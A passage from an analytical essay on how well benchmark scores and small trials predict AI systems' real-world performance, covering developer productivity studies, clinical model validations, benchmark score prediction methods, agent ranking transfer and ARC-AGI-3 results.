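Asking people how much AI helps them avoids this problem, but people can misjudge the effect. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. The developers in that trial had believed that AI sped them up when it had slowed them down, so the survey answers are weak evidence of the true effect.

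### From more code to finished software

Company records avoid some of these problems because they cover developers' everyday work. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests (proposed code changes) within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, but only in the tenth month after the announcement.

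AI probably didn't cause all of that rise. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same months and estimated a 1.46-fold gain from AI by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, and neither estimate was clearly different from zero. However, those methods tend to understate a benefit that grows with practice. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so gains at other companies will probably be smaller.

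The typical pull request nearly doubled in size, so the extra pull requests weren't just the same work split into smaller pieces. Developers had to undo them no more often than before, but people were also checking them less, which makes the stable undo rate weaker evidence that quality held up. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

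An increase in coding doesn't necessarily produce an equal increase in software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

A simple formula shows how such a gap can arise. If coding takes up a share $c$ of the work on a release, and AI makes coding $k$ times as fast, the whole job becomes

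$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/k}$$

times as fast. An increase of 180% makes $k = 2.8$. If coding is 36% of the work, releases speed up 1.3-fold, which matches the 30%. Even instant coding would speed them up only about 1.56-fold, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and test it. Demirer and colleagues didn't measure that 36%, and other explanations are possible. But a forecaster who goes from a coding benchmark to finished products needs some estimate of how much of the work is coding.

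### Beginners in a laboratory

Models also do well on written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they help beginners in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with either internet access alone or internet access plus the leading models of mid-2025. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

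Beginners benefited much more on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised their accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Laboratory work takes much longer than answering questions and requires manual skill, and a beginner may not know what to ask. A forecast based on the computer-based tasks would have greatly overestimated how much models helped in the laboratory.

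The models in the trial may still have helped. Participants with AI tended to get further through the work, and a later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Small improvements are hard to detect when few people finish. If a job has four steps and AI raises the chance of completing each from 50% to 55%, the chance of finishing rises from about 6% to 9%. In a group of 77 people, that means about seven finishers instead of five.

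### What would a newer model change?

Many of these systems are now out of date, so some of the failures may no longer occur. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new versions of Epic's sepsis model on the same patients, over 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Epic had changed the method and adjusted the new version to each health system's past patients. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites, so this time its forecast was about right.

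The table shows the new version with its alert threshold set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

| Health system | AUC | Patients with sepsis | Alerts that were right | Risk score that triggers an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% | 29 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% | 35 |

At least 74% of alerts were still false at every hospital. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than Oregon's, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The scores that trigger an alert also differ so much between hospitals that one hospital's setting could work badly at another.

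The 60% also leaves out some patients. Epic advises ignoring the model's scores in the first hour if a blood count isn't available, and the study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis by the end of that hour. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan, so the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases. Like the unreadable photographs in Thailand, the excluded cases reduced the benefit to patients but not the reported score.

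One mammography system also improved unevenly between versions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the two versions on past images. The newer one gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For cancers that had appeared between screenings, the figure stayed at about 45%. A forecaster who saw only the first result might have expected the new version to help screening miss fewer cancers.

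METR's finding that AI slowed developers by 19% is the most likely to be out of date, because it tested early-2025 tools and the same developers later seemed to work faster with AI. AI's difficulty with large, old projects may last longer. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised pull requests by 44% in repositories started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% rise could be chance. The older repositories also used older technology, so age alone may not be the reason.

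That company's records also raise doubts about forecasting from model releases. Three stronger Claude models came out during the study, but developers who used AI didn't gain measurably more than other developers after any of them. This is weak evidence that the new models made no difference, because only 36 developers still worked without AI by the end and the models may have helped everyone in other ways.

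A higher score on the scenarios would hardly make medical chatbots more helpful. The 2024 models already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on their own, so better medical knowledge could add at most about five points. A newer model might help people more by asking for missing symptoms and making its main recommendation clearer, but Bean and colleagues could not say whether it would. In the laboratory trial, newer models might give fewer wrong answers, but beginners would still need to learn hands-on laboratory skills.

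### What small trials can reveal

Several of these problems were common enough for a small trial to find. If a system rejects 20% of photographs, the chance that a clinic sees at least one rejection among its first 20 patients is

$$1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 99\%.$$

Spending one day in a Thai clinic would probably have revealed problems that a test on 25,326 clear photographs could not. Similarly, Bean and colleagues needed to read only 30 conversations to see that people were leaving out important symptoms. They had also run three small pilots before the main study, which led them to rewrite the instructions and put the scenarios in the second person.

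Hospitals can test a model without risk to patients by running it silently, recording its alerts without showing them to staff. The four health systems did this with Epic's old model after switching to the new one. A silent run reveals missing data and too many false alarms, but it can't show whether doctors would respond to the alerts. Testing that requires giving the model to the people who will use it, as METR did with its 16 developers.

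Small trials are much worse at measuring rare harms. In ordinary Swedish screening, 1.76 women per 1,000 had a cancer that appeared between screenings. A pilot with 2,000 women would probably find only three or four such cases, too few to show whether AI was missing more of them. Even the MASAI trial, with more than 100,000 women, was too small to rule out an 18% increase in these cancers.

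## Do existing scores predict results on an untested kind of task?

Without a version of the task, forecasters can't run even a small trial and have only scores on other tasks. Those scores are a fairly good guide to which models will do best, but a poor guide to how high they will score unless a few models have already been tested on the new task.

### Hiding a score and predicting it

In the basic experiment, researchers collect the scores of many models on many benchmarks, hide some of the scores, predict them from the rest, and check how accurate the predictions were.

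A simple way to predict a new model's score on the hidden benchmark is to take other models' average score on it and add how far the new model usually scores above or below them. The addition works better in log odds than in percentages, which bunch up near 0 and 100. Suppose other models average 30% on the hidden benchmark, or -0.85 in log odds, and the new model usually scores 1.0 above them in log odds. The sum is 0.15, which converts to a forecast of 54%. If the model scores 60%, the forecast was six points too low.

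Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) did this in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* with 84 models and 133 benchmarks. They found published scores for 2,604 of the possible model-benchmark pairs (23%). Their method, BenchPress, makes a sum like the one above and adds a correction for the kinds of task each model is relatively good at. They repeatedly hid half of each model's scores and compared how well several methods predicted them.

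| Prediction | Median error, in points |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's average score | 11.0 |
| That average, adjusted for the model's overall strength | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.5, shown five similar models' scores without any names | 4.7 |
| BenchPress | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5, shown the same scores with names | 3.5 |

GPT-5.5's lead when given the names may come partly from memorized published results, so BenchPress is the fairer test of how well the other scores predict results.

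BenchPress's median error was 4.6 points, but some errors were much larger. A range has to be about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90% of the time. BenchPress was better at ranking models. When two models' scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, it ordered them correctly 92% of the time, compared with 84% for all pairs. It was less reliable at identifying the best models, and its predicted top tenth typically contained only 72% of the true top tenth.

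The results for newly released models look better than they are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted each new model's scores using only older models' scores and a few of the new model's own. Across 27 releases, the typical median error fell from 9.2 points with one revealed score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. But they counted each revealed score as a prediction with no error, which lowers the median. Grok 3 Beta had 21 scores, so with ten revealed, its median error was the smallest of the 11 real errors, about half a point. GPT-5 had 67 scores, so the revealed ones affected its median less, and its error fell only from 4.7 points with five revealed to 4.2 with ten.

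### Ability factors

These predictions work because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Researchers describe this pattern with a few numbers per model, called factors, that reproduce most of its scores. The joined scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses one factor.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto popularised forecasting with such factors. They scored 77 models from 21 families on eight well-known benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. One factor, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Adding a factor for reasoning and one for programming brought the total to about 97%.

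To predict a new task, they fitted

$$\ln\frac{E}{1-E} \approx \beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha,$$

where $E$ is a model's error rate on the task, $S_1$ to $S_3$ are its three factors, and the other letters are fitted numbers. Within a model family, the factors rose in a straight line against the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute, but the formula could still use them all together. Ruan and colleagues report that results from models weaker than GPT-3.5 were enough to predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks precisely, and that programming ability mattered most.

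Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two factors predicted hidden scores best. One is again general ability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The other separates models that are relatively good at coding and long documents from those that are relatively good at online research and competition maths. When they applied Ruan and colleagues' method to their own data, its median error was 5.9 points. The comparison was slightly unfair to the older method, which needs nearly complete scores on a fixed set of benchmarks. They also say the older method suits a harder problem, predicting a strong model's scores when only weaker models are available.

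Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that general ability may largely be a stand-in for model size. If larger models do better at everything, a general-ability factor can predict scores well across models of very different sizes but be little help in predicting which of two equally large models will do better at a new task. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and scores depend on those abilities and measurement error. It predicted scores on withheld subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language tasks, more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' approach.

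The new test can also be very similar to the old ones. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimated the detailed abilities of 41 models from one benchmark and predicted which questions each model would answer correctly on another. The average AUC was between 0.77 and 0.86, where guessing gives 0.5, but all the benchmarks consisted of maths questions.

One result from BenchPress gives more reason to trust forecasts across different kinds of task. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores on 43 benchmarks after removing every other benchmark in the same category, such as all the other maths tests, and the errors did not change detectably. The predictions did get worse when they removed the benchmarks whose scores most closely tracked the ones being predicted. So the useful evidence came from benchmarks with similar patterns of scores, whatever their subject. Some of those similarities may be accidental.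 Scores on a benchmark of professional tasks and one of web searching had a correlation of 0.99, but only five models, all strong, had been tested on both.

### When nobody has taken the new test

In the main BenchPress experiments, the method had access to other models' scores on the hidden benchmark, which indicated roughly how hard the benchmark was. A forecaster facing a new kind of task doesn't know how hard it is. In a further experiment on 23 benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos varied how many other models' scores the method received.

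| Other models' scores visible | Median error, in points | Width of a range that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 32 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 15 | 4.9 | 23 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 23 |

They didn't test predictions made without any results from the new task, but the earlier calculation shows why these would be difficult. A model that is usually 1.0 above the others in log odds should score 54% if the others average 30%, but under 3% if they average 1%. The forecaster can still expect it to beat the others, so its rank is easier to predict than its score. Running even five models on the new task helps because it shows how hard the task is.

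If every model fails the new task, their scores won't help to rank them, but an expert's solution can provide other evidence. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, had models read expert solutions instead of writing their own. At each token, they took measurements such as how highly the model had ranked the expert's choice and how uncertain the model was. A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise the right next step once it has seen the previous ones.

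Patel, Reddy and colleagues tested this on 18 models and six benchmarks of maths, science, programming and professional knowledge. They learned how to combine the measurements from four benchmarks, then ranked the models on the other two. The average rank correlation with the real results was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the best single measurement and 0.36 for loss on general web text. The "expert" solutions came from strong language models, and the researchers kept even the wrong ones, so the method tolerates some mistakes. It still needs solutions to the new task, which may not exist for work that nobody has written down step by step. All six benchmarks also have answers that are easy to mark.

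Existing scores are much less informative when the new task rewards a different quality. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tried to predict which models' replies people would find more helpful or honest. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the average score on five benchmarks had a rank correlation of only 0.04 to 0.20 with these preferences. They then used smaller models to learn how much weight to give each question, which raised the correlation to between 0.33 and 0.71, so the answers contained useful information that was lost in a plain average.

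The preferences came from reward models, which are programs trained to imitate human or AI judgements, so real users might disagree with them. Learning the weights also required about 1,000 models with known preferences, though the researchers found that 20 ideally chosen models could be enough. A forecaster with a new kind of task is unlikely to have results for 1,000 models or to know which 20 to choose.

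### Do agents keep their rank?

An agent's results depend on its scaffold as well as its model. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, stores what it has done and decides when to try again. Bandel and colleagues compared agents on six dissimilar benchmarks in 2026, and Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues report that the rank correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks ranked about 61 to 83 of every 100 pairs of agents in the same order, compared with 50 for unrelated benchmarks. Knowing an agent's rank on one benchmark therefore helps a lot in predicting its rank on another in some cases, and hardly at all in others.

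*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports much higher agreement, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. The study used some of a benchmark's tasks to predict results on the whole benchmark, for eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds. The correlations are high partly because the selected tasks count towards the full score. They also come from the best task-selection method in each comparison. Averages over all the methods were lower, such as 0.85 when predicting later agents from earlier ones. The results show that a leaderboard can rank agents using fewer tasks, but they don't show that the rankings hold on different kinds of task.

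Ndzomga's more useful finding for forecasters is that agents' ranks could still be predicted after changes that made predictions of their scores much less accurate. For agents with familiar scaffolds, scores on the selected tasks explained about 90% of the variation in full scores. For scaffolds not in the fitted data, this fell to 65%, and on a benchmark of web tasks the predictions were worse than guessing the average, although the rank correlation there stayed above 0.90.

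Forecasts can rank agents well but get their scores wrong when a new scaffold makes every agent's forecast wrong by a similar amount. The predicted ranking would be less accurate if the scaffold helped some models much more than others.

Ndzomga recommends choosing tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed, because a task that almost all agents pass or fail can't distinguish between them. This rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The rule would not have worked on a benchmark where every agent scored near zero.

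### Ranking agents by how well their results carry over

Most leaderboards rank agents by their average score. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues want leaderboards to use predictive validity instead, and propose three tests.

- Held-out scenarios: rank the agents on some of a benchmark's tasks and check the ranking on the rest. This is the easiest test, so passing it proves little.
- Cross-subset transfer: rank the agents on all but one kind of task, such as faults in chillers and compressors, and check the ranking on the kind left out, such as hydraulic pumps.
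- Adversarial perturbation: reword the same request, rename the equipment, shift the dates or add irrelevant details.

Cross-subset transfer comes closest to predicting results on an untested kind of task, but a hydraulic pump is still industrial equipment and the agent uses the same tools.

The proposal has a difficulty. Predictive validity is a property of a test, measured over many agents, so by itself it can't put those agents in order. The researchers therefore suggest giving each agent $c$ a score:

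$$PV(c) = \alpha\,\bar{Y}_c - \beta\,\sigma_c - \gamma\,\text{IQR}_c.$$

$\bar{Y}_c$ is the agent's average score, $\sigma_c$ measures how much its rank varies across the three tests, and $\text{IQR}_c$ is the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) of its scores on individual tasks. They haven't set the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and say the formula itself may change.

If tasks are marked only as passed or failed, the interquartile range of an agent's scores is 1 when it passes 60% of them and 0 when it passes 20%. A formula that uses this range to penalise inconsistency would therefore lower the better agent's score but not the worse one's. Partial credit would reduce this problem.

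The researchers also said in advance what results would count against their position. For example, they would abandon it if rankings carried over with a correlation of 0.85 or more on at least two of the three tests, because an ordinary leaderboard would then be good enough. Their evidence so far is mainly the AssetOpsBench contest, where the low correlation for execution came from 13 teams, and 14 related studies of one benchmark. They call this evidence "too thin to confirm" their position.

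### The same training, opposite effects

Using a factor model means assuming that a higher score on familiar benchmarks predicts better results on every other task. This is true on average across different models, because a stronger model usually had more compute and better training throughout. It may not be true when a developer improves one model at one kind of task.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a Gemma model on the same maths problems as their Qwen model. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. A forecaster who assumed that the maths gains would carry over to those tasks, or that one model would follow the other, would have got the direction of change wrong for one of the models.

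The researchers explain this by separating how a model chooses a strategy from how well it carries the strategy out. Reinforcement learning makes a model use the strategies that worked on the training problems more often. This helps on a new task if those strategies also work there, and hurts if they displace the ones the task requires. Because the two models tend to use different strategies before this training, the same training can help one and harm the other.

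They checked part of this explanation on Qwen by collecting 16 answers to each of 240 questions, both before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy absent from the 16 earlier answers to the same question. Qwen could already have used some of those strategies before training, but too rarely for them to appear in 16 answers.

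Training on worked solutions improved performance on other kinds of task even less reliably. The researchers trained both models on 40,000 maths solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Qwen improved on some knowledge and planning tasks and got worse at many others, while Gemma got worse on every kind of task outside maths. Gemma may have declined more because the solutions were written in the style of a different model family.

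The Qwen model had only learned to predict text, while the Gemma model had already learned to follow instructions, and the experiment can't show how much that difference mattered. It does show that a new maths score shouldn't automatically raise the forecast for other work, especially if the developer trained heavily on maths, though maths scores may still be useful for comparing finished models. Differences in how familiar models are with a task create a similar problem, which is why rankings agreed more closely when every model got equal practice before testing.

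### ARC-AGI-3

Forecasts for an unfamiliar task can go badly wrong, as they did for ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, then win. The score also depends on how many moves a system needs compared with people, so winning by long trial and error earns little.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. This result was not apparent from scores on other benchmarks. A month earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. A forecaster who treated that time horizon as a measure of general ability would have expected the model to do reasonably well at games that people find manageable. But players of ARC-AGI-3 have to discover the rules, while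 the rules of a software task are mostly written down or already familiar to the model.

The low first scores also misled anyone who took them as evidence that models were years away from playing such games. Within eight months, in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize, which verified the result. That run used a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, and on the standard set-up the model scored 70.3%.

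This was fast even for a benchmark that follows an S-curve. Going from 1% to 70.3% is a rise of about 5.5 in log odds. On the invented benchmark used earlier to illustrate yearly progress, scores rose by 2.75 a year, so the same climb would have taken two years. Models may have improved faster than that, or developers may have trained them on similar games. A benchmark can also have an unusually steep curve if one missing skill, such as keeping track of what has already been tried, lowers scores on every game. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the scores alone.

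The first score was always weak evidence about later ones, because a model that scores near zero may be close to being able to do the task or far from it. Scores had risen fast on earlier benchmarks, including MATH. On the previous benchmark in the series, *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reported 3% for OpenAI's o3, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% a year and a half later.

The two November set-ups also make the models' ranking uncertain. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, almost nine points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. But Astra gained about 30 points when the set-up was changed, more than three times the gap between the two models. Someone forecasting how either model will handle an unfamiliar program at work needs to know which set-up the workplace will resemble.

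### Which kinds of work have benchmarks?

Every experiment that hides a score and tries to predict it uses benchmarks that somebody chose to build. If those benchmarks cover only some kinds of work, a method that predicts hidden scores well may still fail on other kinds. Researchers have examined benchmark coverage using O\*NET, a US government database that lists the activities involved in each occupation.

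*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matched 452 public benchmarks to O\*NET's 41 broad work activities. Seventeen activities, all physical or managerial, had no benchmark. Among the other 24, "controlling machines and processes" had only one, and "developing objectives and strategies" had only two, one of them a bar exam. "Assisting and caring for others" had 21, but these included general-knowledge tests such as MMLU, which don't measure how well a model would care for someone.

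Agent benchmarks are closer to work than exam questions are, but they raise a similar problem. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, against 1,016 occupations. Even within the kinds of work the benchmarks covered, tasks varied so much in complexity that it was hard to tell from the scores what agents can do.

A score for a whole occupation can come from questions that test only a small part of the job. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) groups its questions by occupation and counts how many of each job's activities they cover. The score on economist questions is 0.88, but the 114 questions cover only two of ten relevant activities. Payroll clerks have three questions, which cover one activity in six.

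Suppose an economist divides their time equally among ten activities, the questions cover two of them, and a model can do 88% of the work in those two. The model could do anywhere from about 18% of the whole job, if it can do none of the other eight activities, to about 98%, if it can do all of them. Asking more questions about the same two activities would hardly narrow that range.

A forecaster can assume that general ability extends to the other eight activities. The BenchPress results make that assumption reasonable for activities that resemble existing benchmarks, at least for ranking models. But most of the scores behind BenchPress come from maths, coding, agent tasks and general knowledge, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that robotics, speech and scientific simulation remain untested. The hidden-score experiment can't yet be run on physical and managerial work because no benchmark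 scores exist for either.
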